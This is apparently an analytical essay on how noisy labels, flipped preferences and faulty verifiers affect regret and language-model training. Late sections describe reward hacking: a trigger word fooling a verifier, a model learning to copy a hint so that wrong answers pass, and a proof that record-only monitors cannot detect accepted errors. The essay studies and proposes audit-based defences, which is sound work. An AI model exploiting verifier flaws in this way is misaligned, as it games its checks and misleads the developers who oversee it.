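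If the two estimates are off by Δ+ and Δ−, the residual flip rates are Δ+/Ĵ and Δ−/Ĵ. Equal errors leave symmetric noise, which doesn't move the threshold. The linear term therefore depends on the difference between the errors, just as α depends on the difference between the rates.

In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues tested how assuming the wrong flip rates affected accuracy on their six datasets. The true rates were equal, at 0, 20 or 40 per cent, and the assumed rates were wrong by 10 to 40 percentage points. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the true rates. Most of the ratios were close to 1, both for the batch method and for three online methods.

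This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The test apparently shifted both assumed rates by the same amount, and if it shifted them in the same direction, it covered only the kind of error that should do little harm according to the theory. Also, at 40 per cent noise, the batch method with tuned rates had barely beaten a constant answer on four of the six datasets, so it had little accuracy to lose.

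### How to estimate the rates

The most direct way to estimate the rates is for developers to establish the correct labels for a random sample of items, at greater expense, and count the overseer's mistakes. If ρ+ is 30 per cent, this audit needs about 2,100 items whose correct label is yes to reduce the standard error to one percentage point. A single audit of any size is not enough for an unlimited run, because the remaining estimation error adds regret in every round. If developers keep auditing a fixed share of the items, the estimation error after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, and the total regret it causes over T rounds is of order √T.

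A less demanding method uses items whose correct label is nearly certain. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, note that the probability of a recorded yes, ρ− + Jη, is lowest when η is zero, where it equals ρ−. They therefore estimate this probability for every training item and take the lowest value as ρ−. The lowest probability of a recorded no gives ρ+ in the same way. If η is never below 5 per cent and J is 0.6, the estimate of ρ− comes out three percentage points too high. But the lowest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too low. The result also depends on how the learner estimates the probabilities. Liu and Tao found that an ordinary probabilistic classifier, such as logistic regression, did not work well, and estimated ratios of probability densities instead.

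Recorded labels can't reveal the rates without an assumption of this kind. Suppose the overseer records yes for 42 per cent of the patches with a certain summary. Perhaps the overseer makes no errors and 42 per cent of the patches are good, in which case the learner should reject them. Or perhaps ρ+ is 40 per cent and 70 per cent of the patches are good, in which case it should approve them. Both explanations predict the same records, so more labels for these patches can't show which is right. Labels for other patches can settle it. If the overseer always records yes for one kind, ρ+ must be zero. The rates are identifiable if some items certainly deserve a yes and others certainly deserve a no. Liu and Tao point out that this matches a condition Scott had used to estimate the reverse probabilities, such as the chance that a recorded yes should have been a no.

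Developers can also try several pairs of rates and keep the pair that gives the best accuracy on held-out labels. Natarajan and colleagues chose their rates by cross-validation in this way. Liu and Tao object that it is slow and has no guarantee of accuracy. The held-out labels are also noisy, which is a more basic problem. For the patches in the first example, rejecting all of them matches 58 per cent of the held-out labels and approving all matches 42 per cent, so cross-validation favours the pair of rates that leads to the wrong policy.

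Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, study a similar choice, using accuracy on noisy held-out labels to decide when to stop training. This is safe under symmetric noise, because the better model still scores higher on the noisy labels. Their theory doesn't guarantee this for other kinds of noise. By this argument, cross-validation is safest when the flip rates are equal, which is also when a learner that counts mistakes doesn't need to know the rates. In their experiments on standard image datasets, however, the method also worked with asymmetric noise. This is probably because nearly every picture in these datasets has one clear answer, and the threshold shift usually doesn't affect items whose labels are certain.

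### Peer loss

Liu and Guo (2020), in *Peer Loss Functions*, propose a loss that doesn't use the flip rates. For each training item, the learner calculates the ordinary loss of its answer against the item's recorded label. It then draws two other items at random and subtracts the loss of its answer on one against the recorded label of the other.

The subtraction removes the bias that the flips introduce. With class-conditional noise, the average loss against recorded labels is J times the average loss against correct ones, plus a term that depends on the learner's answers and the flip rates but not on which answers are correct. The average loss on the mismatched pair contains the same term, so the subtraction cancels it. The average peer loss on noisy labels is therefore J times its average on clean labels, and the same policy minimises both.

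But the policy that minimises peer loss isn't always the most accurate one. When the loss is a count of mistakes, minimising peer loss is equivalent to minimising the sum of the share of true yeses that the policy rejects and the share of true noes that it approves. These two error rates have equal weight, however common each class is. Suppose 90 per cent of items deserve a yes. A policy that approves everything is wrong on 10 per cent of items, and its error rates sum to 1. A policy that rejects a quarter of the true yeses and approves a tenth of the true noes is wrong on 23.5 per cent of items, but its peer loss is lower because its error rates sum to only 0.35.

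Liu and Guo prove that the method finds the most accurate policy in the class when yes and no are equally common, and that otherwise the loss in accuracy is at most the difference between the shares of yes and no. Multiplying the subtracted term by a suitable weight makes the method exact, but that weight depends on the flip rates. They suggest balancing the dataset or tuning the weight on held-out data. Their proof also assumes that all items come from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't directly apply to an online protocol in which an adversary chooses the inputs.

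In their tests, peer loss did well against the corrected loss, even though the corrected loss used the true flip rates. With flip rates of 30 per cent for yeses and 10 per cent for noes, and with balanced classes, a small neural network trained on peer loss was more accurate than one trained on the corrected loss on five of the six datasets they highlight. Its accuracy was 92 per cent rather than 88 on one of those five, and 83 per cent rather than 78 on another. On the sixth dataset it was half a point lower.

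### Rates that change from round to round

An overseer's error rate may also vary over time. Suppose it is 10 per cent in a random half of the rounds and 40 per cent in the others, and that the losses are independent of this split. If the learner can't observe the rate, the chance of a flip is 25 per cent in every round, whatever the correct label, and the flips are still drawn independently. The earlier theorem applies with the average rate, so the multiplier is 2. A learner that can observe the rate can give more weight to the rounds with the lower error rate, which reduces the multiplier to about 1.7.

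The average flip rate must also be the same for every action. Otherwise the learner may settle on a worse action, as with the plain and confident replies, even if each action's own flips are symmetric.

Resler and Mansour study a harder problem, in which the adversary sees the flip rates before it sets the losses. In their main case, each action's flip rate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 50 per cent and changes every round. If the learner also sees the rates, it can correct each recorded loss with the rate for that round, but the corrected losses become enormous as the rate approaches one half. Their algorithm therefore ignores any recorded loss for which 1 − 2ρ is below a cutoff θ. The proof bounds the regret by

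(ln K)/η + ηT/θ + θT

where η is the step size. The last term covers the ignored losses. The middle one comes from the scatter of the rest, because the average of 1/(1 − 2ρ)² above the cutoff is less than 1/θ. The best choices of η and θ give

R(T) ≤ 3T^(2/3) (ln K)^(1/3)

For 100 policies, this bound is about 2,300 after 10,000 rounds and 49,900 after a million. With a constant flip rate of 25 per cent, the corresponding bounds are about 860 and 8,600. Average regret still shrinks to zero, but much more slowly than with the constant rate.

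No algorithm can improve on the power of T here. In the proof, all actions have the same flip rate in a given round. The adversary makes one action better than the others only in rounds with 1 − 2ρ below θ. In the other rounds, every action has a loss of zero, so there is nothing to learn in those rounds. There are about θT rounds with 1 − 2ρ below θ, and by the lower bound for constant noise, the regret over them is at least of order √(θT ln K)/θ, which is again T^(2/3)(ln K)^(1/3). The slow rate therefore comes from rounds in which the overseer's labels are nearly random. If 1 − 2ρ never falls below some fixed level, the same algorithm has regret of order √T.

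Resler and Mansour prove that regret can be proportional to T if the learner doesn't see the rates. Their example has two actions. The better one fails in a random quarter of the rounds, regardless of the noise. The worse one succeeds whenever its flip rate is below 25 per cent and fails whenever it is above.

| Flip rate of the action | Better action, true failures | Better action, recorded failures | Worse action, true failures | Worse action, recorded failures |
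|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 25% | 31.25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 25–50% | 25% | 43.75% | 100% | 62.5% |
| All rounds | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 37.5% |

Over all rounds, the overseer records a failure 37.5 per cent of the time for both actions, so a learner that can't see the flip rates can't tell the actions apart. It chooses the worse action half the time on average, and its regret is T/8. A learner that sees the rates can find the better action by comparing the first two rows.

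Regret is linear in this example because the worse action fails exactly when the overseer is least reliable. The overseer therefore misses 37.5 per cent of that action's failures but wrongly reports only 12.5 per cent of its successes as failures, while both rates are 25 per cent for the better action. So the example amounts to unequal flip rates that also differ between actions. Hidden variation in the noise isn't enough to cause linear regret. If the worse action failed in a random half of the rounds, the overseer would record a failure 50 per cent of the time, and the learner would soon prefer the other action.

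### Rates that depend on the item

Some questions are harder to judge than others. Menon and colleagues analyse noise whose rate ρ(x) depends on the item x but not on its correct label, and is always below one half. If a share η(x) of such items deserve a yes, the share η̃(x) that the overseer records as yes satisfies

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ(x)) (η(x) − 1/2)

The noise moves the share towards one half but never past it, so the best possible classifier is the same for recorded and correct labels. The learner doesn't need to know ρ(x). Menon and colleagues also prove that a classifier's excess error on the correct labels, compared with the best possible classifier, is at most 1/(1 − 2ρmax) times its excess error on the recorded labels, where ρmax is the highest flip rate for any item. If the rate depends on both the item and the correct label, each item has its own shifted threshold.

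The result relies on both kinds of mistake being equally bad. If they aren't, the right decision can depend on the flip rate ρ(x). For example, if approving a bad answer is nine times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the learner should approve only when η(x) is above 90 per cent. If the overseer records yes 59 per cent of the time, a flip rate of 40 per cent means η(x) is 95 per cent and the learner should approve, but a flip rate of 20 per cent means η(x) is 65 per cent and it should reject.

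Menon and colleagues tested this kind of noise on handwritten sixes and sevens. They made flips most likely for digits closest to the boundary between the two classes, to imitate a person who confuses similar shapes. They compared a penalised least-squares classifier with the Isotron, an algorithm that also learns how the probability of a recorded yes rises with the classifier's score.

| Labels flipped | Least squares, accuracy | Isotron, accuracy |
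|---|---|---|
| 16% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 30% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 39% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| 45% | 68.7% | 80.9% |

They first removed the digits that a linear rule couldn't separate clearly, so a perfect linear classifier existed in every test.

When no policy in the class is perfect, flip rates that differ between items can change which policy looks best. A mistake on item x raises the expected disagreement with the recorded labels by only 1 − 2ρ(x), so mistakes count for less on items with higher flip rates. Suppose the overseer flips 5 per cent of labels on easy items and 40 per cent on hard ones, and 30 per cent of all items are hard. Policy A errs only on one kind of easy item, which makes up 10 per cent of all items, while policy B errs on every hard item and no others. A disagrees with 24.5 per cent of the recorded labels and B with 21.5 per cent, so a learner that must choose between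 them settles on B. Its regret relative to A then grows by an average of 20 mistakes every hundred rounds.

Menon and colleagues cite a theorem of Ghosh and colleagues that limits this damage. For a count of mistakes, the policy that best fits the recorded labels has a true error rate at most 1/(1 − 2ρmax) times that of the best policy in the class. The same reasoning works online. If L is the best policy's total true loss, a learner that runs exponential weights on the recorded labels has a total true loss of at most

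(L + 2√(T ln K)) / (1 − 2ρmax)

The noise now multiplies the best policy's mistakes, which grow in proportion to T, as well as the regret. If some policy in the class is perfect, the learner's average loss still falls to zero. But if the best policy errs 1 per cent of the time and ρmax is 40 per cent, the learner may err up to 5 per cent of the time in the long run.

If each item's flip rate is known, the learner can avoid this by correcting each recorded loss with that item's rate. The multiplier on the √T bound is then the root mean square of 1/(1 − 2ρ(x)), which is 2.9 for the mix of easy and hard items above. With 100 policies and a million rounds, regret is at most about 12,400, compared with 200,000 for a learner that always follows policy B.

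## Does the constant factor appear when language models are trained on noisy feedback?

Experiments on language models usually report accuracy after a fixed amount of training, not regret. If random flips only multiply regret by a constant, they should slow training without changing the accuracy it eventually reaches. Experiments that flip each judgment independently roughly fit this prediction, as long as no fixed penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Experiments with wrong answer keys, which repeat the same error every time, don't fit the prediction.

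### Flipped preferences

Many developers train language models on preferences, which they collect by asking people to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the model more likely to write the chosen answers and less likely to write the rejected ones.

For each pair, DPO computes a score s = βh. Here h is the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of the ratio between the chosen answer's probability and the rejected one's, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)). Flipping a preference swaps the two answers and so reverses the sign of s, as in binary classification. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, therefore use the correction for symmetric noise:

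corrected loss = [(1 − ρ) log(1 + e^(−s)) − ρ log(1 + e^s)] / (1 − 2ρ)

Ordinary DPO multiplies each pair's update by a weight between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the model comes to agree with the recorded preference. The corrected version adds ρ/(1 − 2ρ) to every weight, which means adding 2 when the flip rate ρ is 40 per cent. This makes the updates from flipped pairs more harmful, but correctly labelled pairs outnumber them, so the average update is right. An older heuristic, conservative DPO, instead subtracts ρ from each weight, which leaves the bias in place.

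To see what the bias does, suppose one answer in every pair is certainly better. With clean labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as s grows. If 40 per cent of the labels are flipped, the average loss is lowest when the model gives the correct preference a probability of 60 per cent, so s = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The model still ranks the better answer higher, but training stops increasing s much earlier than it would with clean labels.

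Chowdhury and colleagues bound the gap in average reward between the learned policy and the optimal one. With n comparisons and d adjustable parameters, the gap is of order

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ρ)

The number of comparisons needed for a given gap therefore grows no faster than 1/(1 − 2ρ)², the same rate as in the earlier theory.

The proof assumes that labels flip independently at one known rate, and that the chance of preferring an answer is a logistic function of the difference in reward. It also assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation, as when training adjusts only a network's last layer. The starting model's answers must vary enough to reveal the effect of every parameter. For general neural networks, the theorem leaves an error term that more data does not remove.

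In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was close to 1 for positive text. They kept only pairs of continuations with a clear difference in reward, flipped each preference with 40 per cent probability, and trained on 10,000 pairs. They also tested the older two-stage method, which fits a reward model to the preferences and then applies reinforcement learning.

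| Labels and loss | Mean reward, DPO | Mean reward, two-stage method |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flips, no correction | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flips, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flips, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss recovered most or all of the performance lost to the flips. But corrected DPO reached the test's ceiling, so we can't tell from this result how many extra comparisons it needed to make up for the flips. The DPO runs also used each pair only about 1.6 times on average (1,000 batches of 16 pairs), which gave the model little chance to memorise the flipped ones.

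A second experiment used Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, whose flip rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed rates from 10 to 40 per cent and chose 10 per cent because it gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, corrected DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51 per cent, ordinary DPO by 46 per cent and conservative DPO by 39 per cent.

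### Pass-or-fail rewards

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace human judges with a verifier, a program that checks the model's answer against an answer key or runs tests on its code. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and the others less likely.

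A verifier can reject a right answer (a false negative, with probability ρ+) or accept a wrong one (a false positive, with probability ρ−). In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) study how these errors affect p, the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. Their argument, in its simplest form, has three steps.

1. Right answers pass with probability 1 − ρ+ and wrong ones with probability ρ−, so their average rewards differ by J.
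2. Overall, a share q = 1 − ρ+ − Jp of answers pass. The standard deviation of the rewards is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)), and dividing by it turns the difference into J/σ(p).
3. An update lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to p(1 − p) times this difference, because the model learns by comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem. Converting log-odds back into a probability brings in p(1 − p) again.

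If η is the learning rate, the result is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ(p)) p²(1 − p)²

When J is positive, the model's error rate falls towards zero. When J is zero there is no systematic change, and when J is negative the model learns to answer wrongly. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J affects the rate of learning and not its fate. They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with clean rewards. (Their formula for the ratio of the two speeds has 1/J where their own equation and example require J.)

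The factor of two is right when half the answers are wrong and the two error rates are equal. But σ(p) also depends on the noise, so the factor differs between kinds of noise and changes during training. The table below, calculated from the equation, gives the number of steps relative to clean training for two kinds of noise with J = 0.5.

| Wrong answers fall from 50% to | 25% false positives, 25% false negatives | 50% false positives, no false negatives |
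|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 4.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.1% | 14 times | 1.4 times |

With clean rewards, σ(p) shrinks as errors become rare, so GRPO gives more weight to the few that remain. False negatives prevent this, because the rewards in a group still vary when every answer is right. Rad and colleagues show that the error rate after t steps is eventually of order 1/t² without false negatives, but of order 1/t with them.

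In this model, false negatives increase the total error by more than a constant factor. The error rate summed over all steps stays finite when errors fall like 1/t² but grows like ln t when they fall like 1/t. Ben-David and colleagues found the same kind of change, from a constant to a logarithm, for some infinite policy classes. A total of order ln t is still far below the √T of the worst-case bounds.

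Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the verdict on each answer independently and did not penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the test problems. The table shows accuracy after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs.

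| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | Gain, as a share of the clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 23% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | loss |

After a fixed number of steps, the gain is roughly proportional to J, as expected early in training if J sets the speed of learning. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up. The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the equation predicts for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero, pushing J down further.

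The two runs at J = 0.3 need a different explanation from the one Rad and colleagues give. They write that the better result with false negatives supports their finding about late training, but that finding favours false positives. The equation's behaviour early in training does fit the result. When 87 per cent of answers are wrong, σ(p) is 0.19 in the run with false negatives and 0.44 in the run with false positives, so the first should learn about 2.3 times as fast. At that stage false positives add many undeserved rewards to the groups, whereas false negatives only make rewards rarer. Near perfect accuracy, the equation favours false positives instead.

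If noise mainly slows learning, models trained with and without it should perform similarly late in training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports such a result for Qwen3 8B on short programming tasks. When errors were drawn afresh for each group of answers, average reward late in training was within one percentage point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20 per cent, and within about two points at 30 per cent, though the confidence intervals include larger losses. The paper also shows that clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, complicates the claim that noise simply scales the learning signal.

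### A fixed penalty lowers the final accuracy

Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its starting version during training, to keep its language fluent and stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward. If the penalty has a fixed strength, noise can permanently lower the model's accuracy even when J is positive.

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved. Multiplying the starting odds of a right answer by e^(J/β) maximises this objective. If the starting model is right 20 per cent of the time and β = 0.5, clean rewards (J = 1) raise its accuracy to 65 per cent. Noisy rewards with J = 0.5 raise it to only 40 per cent, however long training lasts. Compared with a policy that is always right, the trained model makes 35 more mistakes per hundred answers with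 clean rewards and 60 more with noisy ones. The penalty therefore causes regret proportional to T even with clean rewards, and noise increases that regret.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that, for a fixed penalty, noise also makes final accuracy strictly lower when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. The paper proposes subtracting ρ− from each recorded reward and dividing the result by J. Subtracting the group average then cancels ρ−, so for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction only multiplies the learning signal by 1/J. A developer could get the same effect by multiplying the penalty by J and dividing the step size by J. This resembles the result for exponential weights, where a learner with the right step size needs no correction.

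In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the factor 1/J. The method therefore also estimates the standard deviation of the clean rewards by subtracting the variance that the flips add.

The table below shows the accuracy of two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training with Dr. GRPO and artificial flips. With clean rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3 per cent and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7 per cent.

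| False positives | False negatives | J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

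The correction helped in every row, but it could not remove the extra scatter, which is greatest when J is small. In three rows, the corrected Llama model beat the one trained on clean rewards by up to five points. Removing bias can't explain this, because a corrected reward is at best as informative as a clean one. The paper suggests the correction may also act as regularisation, which helps a model do better on new problems.

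A more realistic test used existing reward models instead of artificial flips. The experimenters estimated the models' error rates on a fifth of the training problems, using right answers and deliberately corrupted copies. One reward model accepted 2 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 39 per cent of right ones. When it supplied the rewards for the Llama model, the correction raised accuracy from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent, the largest gain in mathematics. In programming, where the reward model accepted 53 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 23 per cent of right ones, the correction added 0.1 and 1.5 points.

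Some of these differences may be due to chance. *Noise-corrected GRPO* points out that in ordinary GRPO, correcting the rewards without adjusting the standard deviation should change nothing. Yet in three comparisons, the accuracies with and without this step differed by 0.3, 0.8 and 3.7 points. Gains of two or three points are therefore weak evidence that the correction works, though the largest gains are harder to attribute to chance.

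The gains also don't show that a reward model's errors are random. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time. The correction for Dr. GRPO only strengthens the learning signal relative to the penalty, so it can help whenever that signal points in a useful direction, whether or not the errors are independent.

### Wrong answer keys

Several studies in 2025 reported that models learned almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Shao and colleagues, for example, trained a language model on mathematics problems using only answer keys they had classed as wrong, and its accuracy came within 5 per cent of that achieved with clean keys. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of those keys in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checking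 program had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format.

Zhu and Kang then used an automatic checker, samples inspected by hand and GPT-5 Pro to remove 16.4 per cent of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. A model trained on these keys scored 8.5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics tests than one trained on clean keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, and was 1.5 per cent lower when a tenth were wrong.

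The test with half the keys wrong is more relevant to the constant factor, because those keys still carry useful information. In 2025, Cai and colleagues had proposed backward and forward corrections for this kind of training, assuming that errors are independent and their rates are known. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates and also tried four other improved algorithms. None of the five was consistently better than ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 per cent below ordinary GRPO with clean keys.

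Corrections based on average error rates can fail when the errors differ between problems. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40 per cent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. If the answer key contains that wrong answer, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J = 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. For a similar problem with a correct key, J is 1. If half of the keys are wrong in this way, the average error rates are 50 per cent for right answers and 25 per cent for wrong ones, which gives J = 0.25. The rewards then teach the right answer to half of the problems and a wrong answer to the other half, although the average J suggests slow but successful learning. The correction can't reverse the misleading rewards because it treats both halves alike.

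This noise is fixed for each problem, so it breaks the condition that each judgment have a new, independent chance of error. Zhu and Kang trained for three passes with 16 answers per problem each time, so they graded 48 answers to a problem against the same wrong key, and all 48 verdicts reinforced the same mistake. Fresh flips would have produced contradictory verdicts that mostly cancelled out. The wrong keys also came from the model's own earlier answers, which made them easy to learn. The average reward during training was 149 per cent higher with wrong keys than with clean ones.

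Zhu and Kang also used random whole numbers as keys. Hardly any answer matches such a key, so J is close to zero and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no systematic change. Yet accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 per cent below that of the untrained model. Dividing by the standard deviation may be responsible, because an accidental match gets a normalised reward of 3.9 when it is the only pass among 16 answers.

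Human errors did similar damage. BIRD is a dataset for training models to turn English questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its examples and corrected 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 per cent lower than training on the corrected ones, and the forward correction did not consistently help. The loss was no larger even though 62 per cent of the examples were wrong, which shows that many of the faulty answer keys still carried useful information.

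Wrong answer keys need not ruin training if the model learns methods that apply to many problems. The error in one key stays the same each time its problem is reused, but the errors in different keys may be unrelated. If they are, then over a thousand problems that use the same method, the errors act much like fresh flips and partly average out. This averaging doesn't help a model that memorises each problem's answer separately.

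Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found such differences between models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They replaced some of the reference answers with each model's most frequent wrong answer and trained on 2,048 problems. When at most 30 per cent of the reference answers were wrong, most models did nearly as well as with clean ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on problems about graphs and grids, did worse once half were wrong. Some of the replacement answers may have been right, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang examined, so the models may tolerate fewer wrong answers than these figures suggest.

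On mathematics, the Llama model's average reward during training was almost the same regardless of what share of the answer keys was wrong, so it learned wrong answers as easily as right ones. It also memorised quickly when the keys were correct. When Rahman and colleagues trained on only eight problems, the Llama model came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Many of the Llama model's correct answers came after reasoning that did not support them.

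Preparing the model better before reinforcement learning made it more tolerant of wrong answer keys. Rahman and colleagues trained a basic Llama model on about 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text, then on 43,500 solutions with explicit reasoning. The model then improved during reinforcement learning even when 70 per cent of the answer keys were wrong, whereas the standard instruction-trained version did not. Training on the solutions alone was not enough at that level of noise.

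### Errors that the model can learn to cause

A verifier can also make the same mistake on many problems, for example by accepting any answer with a certain feature. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests how much the consistency of such an error matters. In one experiment, the word "python" in a wrong answer could make the verifier accept it. When the trigger always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50 per cent, the models did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

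These results fit the theory. If a trigger always works, a wrong answer that contains it earns the same reward as a right one, so J between the two is zero. If the trigger works half the time, the wrong answer earns 0.5 on average and the right one earns 1, so the reward still favors the right answer.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a positive average J can be badly misleading when the model can learn to make the errors that the verifier accepts. They trained a small Qwen model to replace a row of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and wrong digits before them, so copying the hint always passed. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples: 30 per cent were correct, 30 per cent were wrong but would pass the verifier, and 40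 per cent would fail.

If the model's first answers had the same mixture, the verifier accepted 43 per cent of wrong answers and all of the right ones, which gives J = 0.57. By Rad and colleagues' equation, the model should have learned the task. Instead, after 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, although only 2.2 per cent of all its answers were right. The verifier was by then accepting nearly every wrong answer, so J had fallen to about 0.01. The equation treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass, but here the model could move from wrong answers that always failed to wrong answers that always passed.

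Right answers and accepted errors earned the same reward, so which became more common depended on whose probability the shared updates to the model's weights raised faster. Moya and colleagues show that accepted errors can then reinforce themselves, because the more often the model produces them, the more they contribute to the next update.

They also prove that developers can't tell from the training record alone whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. Suppose every accepted answer is right in one world and some are wrong in another. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, then every answer, reward and update has the same probability in both, so no monitor that sees only this record can tell the two worlds apart. No adjustment based on the record alone can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing right answers. Developers therefore need some independent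 information about which answers are right.

Moya and colleagues get this information from audits, which establish whether an accepted answer is really correct. Each training update then has three parts.

1. GRPO calculates its usual update from the verifier's rewards.
2. A second calculation finds the direction that most reduces the probability of the errors that the audits have found.
3. The algorithm removes from this direction any part that would speed up or slow down the growth in accepted answers, and adds the remainder to the usual update.

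Because of the third step, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to right answers. Accuracy rose to 97.2 per cent with audits of every accepted answer and was 95.2 per cent with audits of a random quarter. The theoretical guarantee requires the audits to cover all the accepted errors the model produces and the correction to be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull towards them. A random quarter was probably enough here because every accepted error came from the same habit of copying the hint, so lowering the probability of the audited errors also lowered the rest. Audits would have to cover more answers if the model had many unrelated ways to pass with a wrong answer.

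## Is disagreement among human raters noise of this kind?

An audit needs someone who can establish the right answer, but developers often have only several raters who judged the same items and sometimes disagreed. If those raters err independently and at the same rate, developers can calculate the flip rate from how often the raters agree, and then work out how much the flips increase regret.

### Turning agreement into a flip rate

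Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each errs independently with probability ρ, they agree with probability

a = (1 − ρ)² + ρ² = (1 + (1 − 2ρ)²)/2

Rearranging gives 1 − 2ρ = √(2a − 1). The regret multiplier is therefore 1/√(2a − 1), and the label multiplier is 1/(2a − 1). Raters who agree 75 per cent of the time have an implied flip rate of 15 per cent, which multiplies the regret bound by 1.41 and doubles the number of labels the learner needs.

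Papers often report Cohen's kappa instead. Kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both raters say yes half the time, chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa equals 2a − 1, so the label multiplier is 1/kappa.

Published agreement rates range from nearly perfect to barely above chance. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, raters checked answers against factual criteria, such as whether a computed value fell within a tolerance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters decided whether a model's reply broke a particular rule. *RMB* (2024) asked students which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful, and *GDPval* (2025) asked experienced professionals to compare work from their own occupation. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

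| Judgment | Agreement | Implied flip rate | Regret multiplier | Label multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets a factual criterion (*MKA*) | 99.8% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Breaks a rule (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 88.9% | 6% | 1.13 | 1.3 |
| Less harmful reply (*RMB*) | 86% | 8% | 1.18 | 1.4 |
| Better professional work (*GDPval*) | 70.8% | 18% | 1.55 | 2.4 |
| More helpful reply (*RMB*) | 70% | 18% | 1.58 | 2.5 |
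| More persuasive argument (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56% | 33% | 2.89 | 8.3 |

Taken at face value, these figures are reassuring, because even for persuasiveness, where raters disagree almost half the time, about eight times as many labels would make up for the noise. Haste doesn't explain the disagreement in *GDPval*, whose experts spent an average of 109 minutes on their first grading of a task. That paper counts two ties as full agreement and a tie against a decisive verdict as half. If raters had to break ties by coin toss, two ties would match only half the time, so the flip rate for forced choices is probably a little higher than the table shows.

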